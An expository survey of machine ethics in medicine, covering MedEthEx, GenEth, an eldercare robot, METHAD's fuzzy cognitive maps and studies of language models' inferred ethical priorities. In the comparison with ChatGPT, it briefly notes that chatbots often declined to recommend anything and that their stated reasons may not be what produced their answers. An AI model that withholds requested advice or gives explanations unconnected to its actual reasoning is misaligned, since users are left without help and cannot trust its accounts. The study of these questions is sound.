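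With these autonomy scores, though, a machine using the clauses would never notify anyone, even about a missed dose that would kill the patient, because notifying is four points worse for autonomy and no clause allows a loss of more than two. The Andersons' later care robot scores notifying at −2 and reminding at 0. That gap is only two points, so a serious enough harm could justify notifying the overseer under a rule like MedEthEx's. The people who set the autonomy scores therefore decide whether a machine using these clauses can ever notify the overseer.

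### GenEth's dialogue with ethicists

MedEthEx's designers had fixed its duties and scale before the program learned anything. Anderson and Anderson's (2014) *GenEth* describes a program that develops both in conversation with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then adds cases one at a time. For each case, the ethicist states which action is right, which ethically relevant features are involved, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and how strongly each is present. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the right action, and a duty to minimise it if it is present in the wrong one.

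GenEth also detects when two cases have the same description but opposite verdicts. Either one verdict is a mistake, or the description leaves something out and the ethicist must add a feature or allow finer degrees of an existing one. If someone had scored the antibiotic and chemotherapy refusals only by sign, GenEth would have flagged the contradiction as soon as the ethicist entered the second verdict.

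The program starts with a clause whose bounds are all at their lowest, so that any action is preferable to any other. It then raises the bounds until the clause covers no negative example, the reverse of the direction described for the minor remedy. If raising the bounds excludes a positive example, the program adds another clause to cover it.

The Andersons' worked example is about when an automatic system should take control of a car. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the system should leave the driver alone. In a later case, a bale of hay is ahead, and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. The driver starts to brake, and the system should take over. The ethicist needed wider scales for harm and for collisions to describe that case, and GenEth extended both.

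GenEth derived five clauses from six cases. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it is at least a point better for staying in lane, and under another, if it is at least a point better for preventing a collision. If a car can avoid a collision only by leaving its lane, staying and leaving are therefore each preferable to the other. MedEthEx's rule can give the same result for a safer drug and a more effective one. The Andersons expected further cases to refine the principle, and a driving case like this one would require GenEth to change at least one of those two clauses.

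They preferred this technique to other kinds of machine learning partly because ethicists agree on so few cases and partly because its results can be explained. Each clause can be traced to the case that produced it, so a machine could justify trying again with one patient by citing a similar earlier patient. They considered support vector machines, a statistical method for sorting examples into classes, almost useless for explanation. Decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions, covered fewer new cases. A program can also learn by adjusting numerical weights, as METHAD does.

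### A care robot that sorts its actions

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, report putting a learned principle into a simulated robot and a real one. The robot is a Nao, a small humanoid, and it has the six actions and seven duties described earlier. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out how it chooses:

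1. It reduces its sensor data and initial instructions to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "battery low", "time for a medication reminder" and "patient refused medication".
2. A decision tree turns the perceptions into a score for each action on each duty. The program built this tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied.
3. The robot sorts the six actions, using the learned principle to compare them in pairs, and performs the one at the top.

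*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows the scores for one situation, in which the robot reminds the patient. The other three duties score 0 throughout.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
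| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Adding up the scores would leave charging, reminding and seeking a task tied at −1. The learned principle breaks the tie in favour of the reminder, the only action that honours a commitment.

Sorting works only if the learned relation is asymmetric and transitive. Ties must also carry over, so that if a ties with b and b with c, a ties with c. Otherwise the top action may depend on the list's starting order. With the religious patient's circle, any of the three actions could come first. The robot chooses a new action about ten times a second, so a faulty ordering might also make it switch back and forth between tasks.

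GenEth's learning procedure doesn't guarantee that a principle will rank actions transitively, although the GenEth paper presents a principle as defining a transitive relation that divides the actions into ranked groups, and *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) repeats this. Liao and colleagues describe the principle as complete and consistent with respect to its training cases, meaning that it covers every positive example and no negative one. But each training case compares only two actions, so a principle that fits every case can still rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. MedEthEx's rule fits all four of its training cases and contains a cycle of this kind.

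For this robot, the designers could settle the question by checking every situation. Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow at most 1,024 situations, and six actions form 30 ordered pairs. A computer could make those roughly 31,000 comparisons almost instantly and list every situation where the ordering fails. An ethicist could then add a verdict for each of those situations.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that systems like this one depend on someone or something having already turned the situation into a suitable form. Case studies of these systems either do this very simply or have the information supplied. A robot with only one perception for "refused medication", for example, can't record the difference between a patient who says "no, thank you" and one who says "not until I've finished my tea".

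Liao and colleagues also concede that the robot could not yet explain its choices, because the software left the links between perceptions, scores, clauses and cases implicit. They propose restating that knowledge as a network of arguments, so that the reasons for rejecting an action are as available as those for choosing one.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth's principles, the Andersons adapted Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. In their version, an ethicist and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's.

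The test had 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, search and rescue, assisted driving, and whether to reconsider a patient's refusal of treatment. GenEth had learned from about 60% of these cases, and the rest were new. Five ethicists, including the one who worked on the project, took the test, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's.

The project's ethicist agreed with every answer. The other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions, for agreement rates of 89%, 89%, 86% and 75%. Without the project's ethicist, the overall rate falls to 85%. All five agreed with the system on 17 of the questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

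These are respectable results for such a small test, but most of the questions repeated cases the system had already seen, which makes it look better than it is. The ethicists also disagreed most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma the Andersons first developed the method for. The Andersons suggested that a system was less likely to operate in that area because it is so ethically sensitive, and that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would improve agreement. Rewording probably would improve agreement, but it would also make each question more like the scores the machine uses, and so a weaker test of whether those scores capture what matters.

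In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) reject this kind of test as a standard for autonomous systems, because a machine that imitates acceptable answers may still reason badly or deceive its judges. They would prefer that designers build systems that openly base their decisions on stated norms, and then verify how those systems behave.

The charge of deception is weak here, because GenEth draws its answers from clauses that anyone can read, which already gives it much of the openness that Arnold and Scheutz want. But they are right about reasoning. Anyone who shared the views of MedEthEx's builders would give its rule full marks on all 18 refusals, and the test would reveal none of the 151 contradictions. Checking the clauses quickly reveals all of them, though designers still need ethicists to judge the answers, preferably ones who did not help to build the system.

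### Whether intuitions are a good enough basis

Hooker and Kim object to learning from verdicts at all. They write that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments show morally irrelevant details can sway intuitions. They add that professional ethicists' intuitions are not much different from anyone else's, though they acknowledge that the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not study their intuitions directly. They also think it odd to build machines to avoid human error and then train them on human judgements.

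The Andersons reply in *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) that making ethical decisions every day does not make everyone an expert, since the field requires much study. They also do not treat a single intuition as final. They follow the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which they describe as generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the result on further cases, and repeating the process. They expect ethicists to agree more readily about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other. Where ethicists do disagree, GenEth can show whether they disagree about which features matter, how strongly those features are present, or how much weight they deserve.

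These replies are fairly convincing for easy cases but less so for refusals, where the ethicists in the Andersons' test disagreed most. The four training verdicts came from one book and one member of the team. Another team with different views could train the same program on different verdicts and get a rule that fits those verdicts equally well.

Hooker and Kim also object to how the Andersons score autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false testimony that sends a manager to prison, because this will please the media and raise the share price. They argue that if 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to score −10,001 to rule out the false testimony, yet −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder.

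This would be a serious problem for a rule that adds up scores, but the learned clauses don't add them up. If the false testimony is four points worse for the manager's autonomy, no clause permits it, however many people gain. If it is only two points worse, the facial surgery clause would permit the testimony for a large enough benefit. So the objection doesn't apply to the clauses themselves, but it does show how much their verdicts depend on the autonomy scale.

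Hooker and Kim would replace intuitions with principles derived from the consistency of an agent's reasons. They express every action as a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and a plan must pass three tests:

- The reasons must still make sense if everyone who has them acts on them. Someone who steals a watch because it is easy fails this test, because if everyone did so the shop would lock the watches away.
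- The plan must not interfere with other people's own coherent plans.
- It must produce at least as much expected benefit as any other available plan that passes the first two tests.

When they apply this to the missed dose, they conclude, contrary to the Andersons, that the robot should notify the overseer. The patient may not want the overseer to know, but that is a preference and not a plan, so notifying violates nobody's autonomy, and it does some good. If the institution would respond by withdrawing privileges, it must first have obtained the patient's informed consent to being reported. Asking patients on admission what a robot may report seems sensible whatever theory a designer prefers.

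The definition of autonomy is harder to accept. Under this definition, trying again to persuade the religious patient would apparently not violate his autonomy, because he could still refuse, so the doctor should keep arguing whenever it might help. Many patients would find that disrespectful. Hooker and Kim say that the human judgement left in their method concerns matters of fact, but a designer who adopts their definition has already made an ethical choice.

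### A utilitarian alternative

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, accept that a machine's verdicts should match intuition but doubt that it needs several duties to do so. The Andersons prefer Ross's account partly because it allows "needed exceptions" to any single principle. Lucas and Comstock reply that this begs the question, because someone who thinks that only producing happiness matters will not agree that the exceptions are needed.

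Satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism judges each act by the happiness it produces and requires a good enough result, not the best possible one. Its defenders argue that it gives the intuitively correct answer in well-established practical cases and reaches the same verdict as the duty-based approach in the Andersons' example of a robot that must decide when to override an elderly patient's wishes.

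Agreement on that example can't show which theory is better. The religious patient is a more useful test because the two theories seem to give different answers. Another conversation would mildly annoy him and might save his life, so an act utilitarian would probably try again, and letting him die of a curable infection hardly seems good enough. A utilitarian could reply that patients are happier overall when doctors respect considered refusals, but that argument supports a general practice, and an act utilitarian has to judge this particular conversation by its own consequences.

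## Learning weights from ethics committee cases

METHAD, the advisory program with the twenty questions, also learns from cases that people have already decided, but it learns weights instead of clauses. No weighted sum of the duties could get all four refusals right, but METHAD doesn't have this limit because it passes each sum through a curve.

### Named concepts and weighted links

Meier and colleagues built METHAD as a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named concepts joined by weighted links. A concept, or node, can be a fact about the patient, such as whether they are of age, or something more abstract, such as beneficence. A link's weight is positive if more of the first concept produces more of the second, as greater decisional capacity produces more autonomy, and negative if more of the first produces less of the second, as a loss in quality of life lowers non-maleficence. METHAD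 has 21 nodes and 54 links.

Each node holds a number. To update a node, the program takes every node that links to it, multiplies that node's value by the weight of the link, and adds up the results. It then puts the total through an S-shaped curve, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

aᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · aⱼ(t) ), where a common choice of curve is σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here aⱼ(t) is the value of node j at step t, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the link from node j to node i. The program repeats the update until the values stop changing, then reads the output node. An output near 0 means strong opposition to the treatment, and one near 1 means strong support.

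### The four refusals on a small map

A map with six nodes is enough for the refusal dilemma. Three are inputs: the harm at stake, the benefit at stake, and the strength of the patient's claim to decide. Each input is the absolute value of the matching MedEthEx score difference, divided by 4, so the religious patient's inputs are 1, 1 and 0.75. Harm and benefit each feed the "medical need" node with a weight of 3, and the patient's claim feeds the "autonomy" node with a weight of 2. Medical need then feeds the output with a weight of 20, and autonomy feeds it with a weight of −25. These weights are made up for the example and are not METHAD's.

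For the religious patient, the calculation goes like this:

1. Medical need is σ(3 × 1 + 3 × 1) = σ(6) = 0.998.
2. Autonomy is σ(2 × 0.75) = σ(1.5) = 0.818.
3. The output is σ(20 × 0.998 − 25 × 0.818) = σ(−0.49) = 0.38.

Another update changes nothing, so the map has settled. An output below 0.5 means that the professional should accept the refusal.

| Case | Medical need | Autonomy | Output | Recommendation |
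|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 0.998 | 0.818 | 0.38 | Accept |
| Minor remedy | 0.818 | 0.731 | 0.13 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.68 | Try again |
| Facial surgery | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.68 | Try again |

The map gets all four answers right because its curve flattens out at high stakes. The religious patient has twice as much at stake medically as the cancer patient, but his medical need is only slightly higher (0.998 against 0.953), so a modest increase in autonomy is enough to outweigh the difference. The curve acts as a soft version of the threshold in the three-line rule.

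The map's recommendations are also sensitive to small changes in its weights. If the other weights stay the same, the weight from autonomy to the output has to lie between about −24.4 and −26.1 to fit both cases. At −24 the map recommends arguing with the religious patient, and at −27 it recommends accepting the cancer patient's denial. In maps with loops, the values may also oscillate without ever settling.

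### Fitting the weights

A designer can set the weights of a fuzzy cognitive map by hand. Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, used a genetic algorithm instead, a search method that borrows from evolution. For METHAD, one guess is a complete set of 54 weights, and the search runs as follows:

1. The algorithm creates a pool of random guesses.
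2. It runs every guess on the training cases and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers.
3. It combines the best guesses to breed a new pool.
4. At intervals it changes some weights at random, to keep variety in the pool.
5. It stops when a guess is good enough, or when a set number of generations have brought no improvement.

The training cases came from published collections of medical ethics cases. For each case, the team entered the answers to METHAD's questions and a label, which is the output the program should learn to give. They also added copies of the cases, each with one answer changed, so that the algorithm could learn which answers matter in which circumstances.

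Meier and colleagues chose this kind of model as a compromise. They thought that clauses like MedEthEx's, which are either true or false, would work badly for unclear cases and grow into a long, convoluted list. Deep neural networks need far more data, and people don't assign meanings to their nodes. Because the chosen model has named nodes, the ethicists on the team could suggest which concepts to include and which to connect, and could later compare the learned weights with their own views.

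That last advantage is real but limited. A link's effect depends on where the receiving node is on its curve. In the small map, the harm has a weight of 3 for both the cancer patient and the religious patient, but removing it reverses the recommendation only for the cancer patient. A random search can also find different sets of weights that fit the same cases about equally well, so the set an ethicist reads may be a product of chance.

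### Agreement on unseen cases

The team had only 69 original cases for fitting 54 weights, so they used three-fold cross-validation. They split the cases three different ways, each time training on two thirds and testing on the other third, and kept the mix of case types the same. Because the genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten models on each split and averaged the results. An output of 0.5 or more counted as recommending the treatment.

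| Kind of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
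| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

On average, METHAD's outputs differed from the labels by 0.11 in training and by 0.23 on unseen cases. A gap like this is normal with so little data. Each training set held about 46 original cases, fewer than the number of weights, so the search could easily fit the peculiarities of individual cases. The varied copies reduce this problem, but a copy adds much less information than a new case. A builder who repeats the test should keep all the copies of a case on the same side of the split, or the program will be tested on near-duplicates of its training cases.

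The 75% figure is fairly imprecise. It represents about 52 of the 69 cases, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 64% to 84%. Training ten models per split reduces the effect of chance in the search but doesn't add any patients. The uncertainty is much greater for individual kinds of case. The 92% for refusals represents about ten of 11 cases, with an interval of 62% to 98%, and the 27% for mental health is based on three cases. The intervals are also valid only if the cases are a random sample of what hospitals see, and textbook cases are not.

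### What the 0.5 cut-off hides

The percentages depend on a cut-off that discards most of the information in the program's output. In one of Meier and colleagues' two examples, an output of 0.45 counts as wrong when the ethicists' label is 0.6, though the two are close. In the other, an output of 0.55 counts as right when the label is 1.0, though the ethicists were certain and the program was nearly undecided.

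Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that the scale has no neutral midpoint, which they think biases METHAD towards intervention. An output of exactly 0.5 counts as approval, but exact ties must be rare, so this can't affect many recommendations. The more serious problem is that the test has no "unsure" result. Since the average deviation on unseen cases is 0.23, an output between about 0.27 and 0.73 could easily be on the wrong side of 0.5. Users see the number itself, and Meier and colleagues intend it to help identify borderline cases that need more scrutiny. A builder could go further and have the program refer every case in that range to a person, then report how many cases remain and how often the program is right about them.

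Coin and Dubljević also suspect that METHAD is biased towards intervention because it counts outcomes twice, once as benefits and once as harms, and leaves out fairness. The double-counting argument seems weak, because a treatment's possible benefits and possible harms are different quantities, and the search can reduce the weight of either. But METHAD did lean towards intervention in one kind of case, for a different reason.

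### Competent refusals

Early versions of METHAD failed on the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. When a fully competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, the output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the label. The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion, and the religious patient who refuses the antibiotic is a similar case. If the label for such a case were 0.1, the output would be between 0.4 and 0.7, so METHAD would sometimes recommend the treatment.

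If METHAD recommends the treatment here, it is recommending that doctors treat a competent adult against his will. That mistake is worse than any MedEthEx can make, because MedEthEx can at most recommend another conversation.

The cause was the mix of training cases. Patients usually want treatment with a large benefit and little risk, so autonomy and benefit supported the same decision in the great majority of cases. When two inputs nearly always agree, a program can match the labels using either one, and it has few examples from which to learn what to do when they conflict. Meier later explained that the database held too few religious refusals for the algorithm to learn the overriding force of autonomy.

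The team fixed this by adding more variations of cases in which autonomy is the deciding factor. In a published example, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. METHAD's output first rises sharply because the medical benefit is very large, then falls as the patient's decisional capacity takes effect, and METHAD ends up recommending against the treatment. Agreement on unseen cases is also highest for refusals, probably in part because of the added examples.

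Still, adding examples can't guarantee that the mistake won't return. The genetic algorithm selects weights by how closely the results match the labels overall, so the selected weights may get one refusal wrong if they do slightly better on other cases. All the cases share the same 54 links, so later training on futile treatment, for example, can change the answers for refusals. The new examples also cover only the combinations of answers that someone thought to include.

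A builder can guarantee that the program never recommends a treatment a fully capable adult has refused by applying a fixed rule before the network. This adapts the first line of the threshold rule to METHAD's actions. The network would then advise only on the remaining cases, where weighing is more appropriate. The rule would still depend on someone rating the patient's capacity correctly, as the network does.

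### Committee decisions as labels

Any program that learns this way needs examples with the right answers, and in ethics it is hard to say where those answers should come from. Meier and colleagues considered three sources. They rejected court judgments because courts consider factors irrelevant to medical ethics, and public surveys because a survey can't convey all the detail of a clinical case. They chose cases that had come before clinical ethics committees, and took them from books instead of their own hospital's records to reduce regional and national influences.

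However, not all the labels are committee decisions. The book often suggested a solution, and where it didn't, the team's ethicists specified what a committee would most likely decide. The 75% therefore partly measures how well METHAD predicts the judgments of its makers' colleagues. The Andersons' test of GenEth has the same weakness.

The project's website, *METHAD* (Meier, Hein and colleagues), lists 26 sets of authors who have responded to the project. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) raise one of the most important objections to the labels. They compare METHAD with programs that detect lung cancer in scans. Those programs can outperform radiologists because their training includes early scans in which radiologists missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. No later test reveals that an ethics committee was wrong, so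 a program that learns only from committees' verdicts can at best match the committees.

This is largely right, though matching a good committee would be very useful at night, when no committee is available. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues agree, and add that a program trained on the verdicts of many committees might avoid the failings of any one of them. Pooling verdicts would cancel out random errors but would not remove a prejudice that most committees share.

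Their other objection is that the training cases are too easy. Committees need help with cases like that of Charlie Gard, a British baby, where the question was whether a tiny chance of an acceptable life justified months of painful intensive care. The trade-offs that ethicists accept in simple cases may not carry over to one like this. The project chose easier cases deliberately. Its description, *METHAD* (2024) by the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich, specifies situations with a common understanding of which resolutions are permissible. That makes the labels more reliable, but the test results then give little evidence of how the system would handle the cases on which clinicians would most want advice.

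Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest training on very large samples of ordinary people's judgements about short, simple cases. This avoids the problem of detail and would supply far more than 69 examples. But the program would still be limited by the judgements it learns to match, in this case the public's, and it would rely even more on simple cases to learn how to handle hard ones.

Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, want the training data to include the values of the people whom the decisions affect, such as patients, families and communities. Patients can enter their own preferences into METHAD, but the weights given to those preferences come entirely from ethicists' verdicts. The builders could act on this suggestion by having patients and relatives label the same cases. Where their labels differed from the ethicists', the builders would at least know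 which recommendations depend on who was asked.

A label also leaves out the reason for a decision. "Do not treat" is the right answer both for the Jehovah's Witness, who refuses a treatment that would help, and for a dying patient who requests an operation that would not. Lindblom and Gustavsson (2026) argue in *Computer programs for moral advice* that such programs should learn from information about reasons instead of preferences. They are criticizing a proposal to train AI on surveys of people's moral views, but their argument also applies to METHAD. If each label had come with the principle that decided the case, the builders could have checked whether the autonomy node was working as intended before METHAD got the refusal cases wrong.

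Lindblom and Gustavsson also warn against confusing a prediction with a judgement. An output of 0.9 from METHAD is a prediction that ethicists would favour the treatment. A clinician may well find that useful, but it isn't a further reason to treat the patient.

Meier and colleagues answered some of their critics in *Clinical Ethics* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022). In the reply's abstract on PhilArchive, they divide the commentaries into concrete criticism of how they developed METHAD and the general question of whether anyone should use such systems. They had already granted in their original article that committees' decisions are not morally objective, but defended them as adequate labels for a program meant to replicate committees' recommendations. That defence is reasonable as long as users know this is the program's goal.

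### METHAD and chatbots

In 2026 Meier compared METHAD with chatbots, mainly ChatGPT. His evidence about ChatGPT's ethical reasoning comes from a single case that other researchers gave the GPT-4 version in 2023. In that case, a woman 36 weeks pregnant is in labour, and a complication puts her and the baby at risk. She refuses a caesarean section and insists on a vaginal delivery.

ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles. Meier thinks it handled beneficence and justice well but repeatedly confused what the patient wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that overriding her refusal would be ethically the same whether the danger was to her alone or to the baby as well. Meier thinks the cases differ because only a danger to the baby could justify overriding her. Even that is disputed, and English law lets a competent pregnant woman refuse a caesarean whatever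 the risk to the baby. But he is right that the dilemma depends on this distinction and that ChatGPT blurred it.

Both systems had trouble with refusals of treatment by competent patients, though they work in completely different ways. The METHAD team could trace the problem to the training cases and correct it. One answer from a 2023 chatbot isn't enough to show that chatbots share the weakness, and Meier notes that a model's successors may not have the same faults.

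He finds it difficult to compare the two systems numerically because their inputs and outputs have such different formats. This problem seems solvable. Someone could describe METHAD's 69 cases in words, ask a chatbot to rate each treatment from 0 to 1, and compare the chatbot's and METHAD's ratings with the labels. The main difficulty would be that the chatbot's training data may have included the casebooks.

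Users can inspect METHAD's weights, although it gives no reasons for its answers. A chatbot does give reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer. Chatbots also often declined to recommend anything, partly because their makers restrict what they may say. In the caesarean case, ChatGPT listed considerations without choosing, whereas METHAD always outputs a number. Meier's ideal adviser would combine a precise verdict with a justification in words. Until one exists and is much more accurate, he would use both kinds of system for teaching and leave decisions about real patients to people.

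## Letting a language model choose

A language model can choose an action without duty scores, clauses or weights. A designer describes the patient in ordinary words, lists the permitted actions and asks the model which one to take. The description can include details that a fixed scale would lose, for example that the patient is refusing a tablet because the last nurse was rude to her.

The drawback is that a language model has no stated rule, or even a short list of weights like METHAD's. Its choice is computed from billions of numbers that nobody has given a meaning, which also makes it hard to prove anything about its behaviour. Asking a model how it ranks autonomy against harm may not reveal how it will choose. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which models' choices did not match their stated values, so they gave models many cases and inferred the models' priorities from their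 choices.

### From choices to priorities

In January 2026 the team gave VALUEPRISM's 50 two-option cases to 12 models, ten times each. They instructed each model to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient, and to recommend one of the two options even if both were poor. The researchers used a setting that lets a model's answers vary between runs, and withheld the tags that link each option to the four principles. A smaller model then read each reply and recorded the recommendation. Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered the same cases once each.

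The researchers fitted a logistic formula to each model's answers:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J

Here p is the proportion of runs in which the model chose the first option. Each Δ is the first option's tag minus the second's on one principle (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence or justice). Each w is the weight of that principle. The left side is 0 when the model picks both options equally often, and it rises as the model favours the first. A program finds the four weights that best fit all 50 cases together, then turns them into shares that add up to 100%:

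share of principle v = e^(w_v / 0.262) / Σ e^(w_u / 0.262), summing over all four principles u

The team found the number 0.262 by simulating 500 artificial decision-makers with known priorities and checking which value recovered those priorities best.

Here is a small invented example with two cases and three principles.

1. A patient refuses an operation that would greatly improve his life. Accepting promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and trying again does the reverse, so Δ_A = 2 and Δ_B = −2. The model accepts in 7 runs out of 10. Since ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, w_A is 0.424 higher than w_B.
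2. A patient with a head injury wants to go home before the observation period ends. Letting her go promotes autonomy and violates non-maleficence, and keeping her does the reverse, so Δ_A = 2 and Δ_N = −2. The model lets her go in 4 runs out of 10. Since ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405, w_A is 0.203 lower than w_N.
3. Only the gaps between weights affect the shares, so w_A can be set to 0, which makes w_B −0.424 and w_N 0.203. Dividing by 0.262 and taking exponentials gives 1 for autonomy, 0.20 for beneficence and 2.17 for non-maleficence.
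4. The shares are 30% for autonomy, 6% for beneficence and 64% for non-maleficence.

The shares make leanings look stronger than they are. Beneficence gets only 6%, although it prevailed over autonomy in three runs out of ten.

### Twelve models and 25 physicians

The models rarely changed their answers between runs. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer in all ten runs for at least half of the cases. A typical model gave the same answer in at least nine runs for 82% of the cases. When the team removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of replies still recommended one of the options.

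The physicians disagreed widely. In the median case they split about 18 to 7, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.244.

How much a model's answers varied on a case was not a useful sign of how much the physicians disagreed about it. The correlation between the two averaged −0.005, and the highest for any model was 0.29.

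The table gives the inferred shares. The last row comes from a rerun in July 2026. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician panel | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 22% | 33% | 21% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
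| Qwen 3 Max | 19% | 67% | 6% | 8% |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17% | 27% | 16% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 46% | 16% | 26% |
| Sonar Pro | 13% | 16% | 32% | 39% |
| GLM 4.6 | 11% | 52% | 15% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 8% | 43% | 9% | 40% |
| Kimi K2 | 7% | 59% | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% | 69% | 13% | 6% |

Four of the original 12 models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) were further from the panel's overall profile than 95% of individual physicians. All four gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the panel. GLM 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick gave it about as little, but their overall profiles were closer to the panel's. Individual physicians gave autonomy between 17% and 81%, so six models gave it less weight than any physician did.

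Suppose one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and the other does the reverse. Based on the formula and the published shares, GPT-5.2 would choose autonomy in about 22% of such cases and the physicians in about 56%. A share of 6% therefore does not mean that autonomy wins 6% of the time. The large gap between GPT-5.2 and the physicians matters for refusals of treatment, where a competent patient's wishes are often the only consideration on one side.

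The models' choices did not depend much on wording. The team reworded the value-laden phrases in each case and gave the new versions to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even when the rewording replaced nearly every word in a phrase, fewer than 9% of answers differed from the model's usual one, compared with 3% when the team repeated the original case. Reversing the meaning of a phrase, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, raised the figure to 23%, so the models were responding to content. More than three quarters of answers stayed the same after a reversal. Sometimes that is right, because the other considerations are strong enough to decide the case on their own, but the overall rate does not show how often.

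### How far to trust the percentages

The exact shares are much less certain than they look in the table. When the team replaced the original tags with the ones that physicians later assigned, the top-ranked principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full order of principles for only two. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed less. A different statistical method raised the panel's share for autonomy from 44% to 56%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that GPT-5.2 gives autonomy less weight than these physicians do, but not that its share for autonomy is 6%.

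The panel was also a convenience sample, mostly from American academic hospitals. Physicians elsewhere might put less weight on autonomy, and compared with them, some of these models would look more typical.

A more serious limit is that the formula gives each principle one weight for all cases. Suppose a model answers all four of the Andersons' refusal cases correctly. The tags don't distinguish the religious patient from the cancer patient, or the minor remedy from the facial surgery, so the formula would treat the model as accepting the refusal half the time in each pair. The best fit would give autonomy and beneficence equal weight and non-maleficence a weight of zero, as if the model ignored harm. A model that followed a sensible threshold could therefore look as if it had no settled view.

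The profiles also differ between versions of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol gave autonomy twice the share that GPT-5.2 did, and its usual recommendation was different in six of the 50 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol fell just inside the physicians' range. A hospital that checks one version and then accepts an automatic update has in effect changed its policy for some patients without deciding to.

### Other dilemmas, other priorities

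Later studies suggest that a model's apparent priorities depend heavily on the cases it is given. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 208 two-option dilemmas about rare diseases. Every model chose justice more often than any other principle, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was at stake. The models mostly favoured distributing resources equally, and less often giving priority to the sickest. When autonomy and beneficence clashed directly, the models consistently preferred autonomy, whereas in VALUEPRISM, 11 of the 12 models gave beneficence the larger share.

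The two studies mostly used different models and measured priorities differently, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But a designer who had read only one would expect the wrong behaviour in the other's cases, so it makes sense to test a model on the dilemmas it will actually face.

Zhao and colleagues also report what they call an authority bias. In three GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that favoured autonomy were 5.7 times as high when the decision belonged to an individual as when it belonged to a committee. The evidence for this bias is weak because they sorted existing cases by who was deciding, and committees tend to get different problems, such as sharing out scarce treatment. There may have been stronger reasons to favour autonomy in the individuals' cases. An easy way to settle the question would be to change only the decision-maker in each case.

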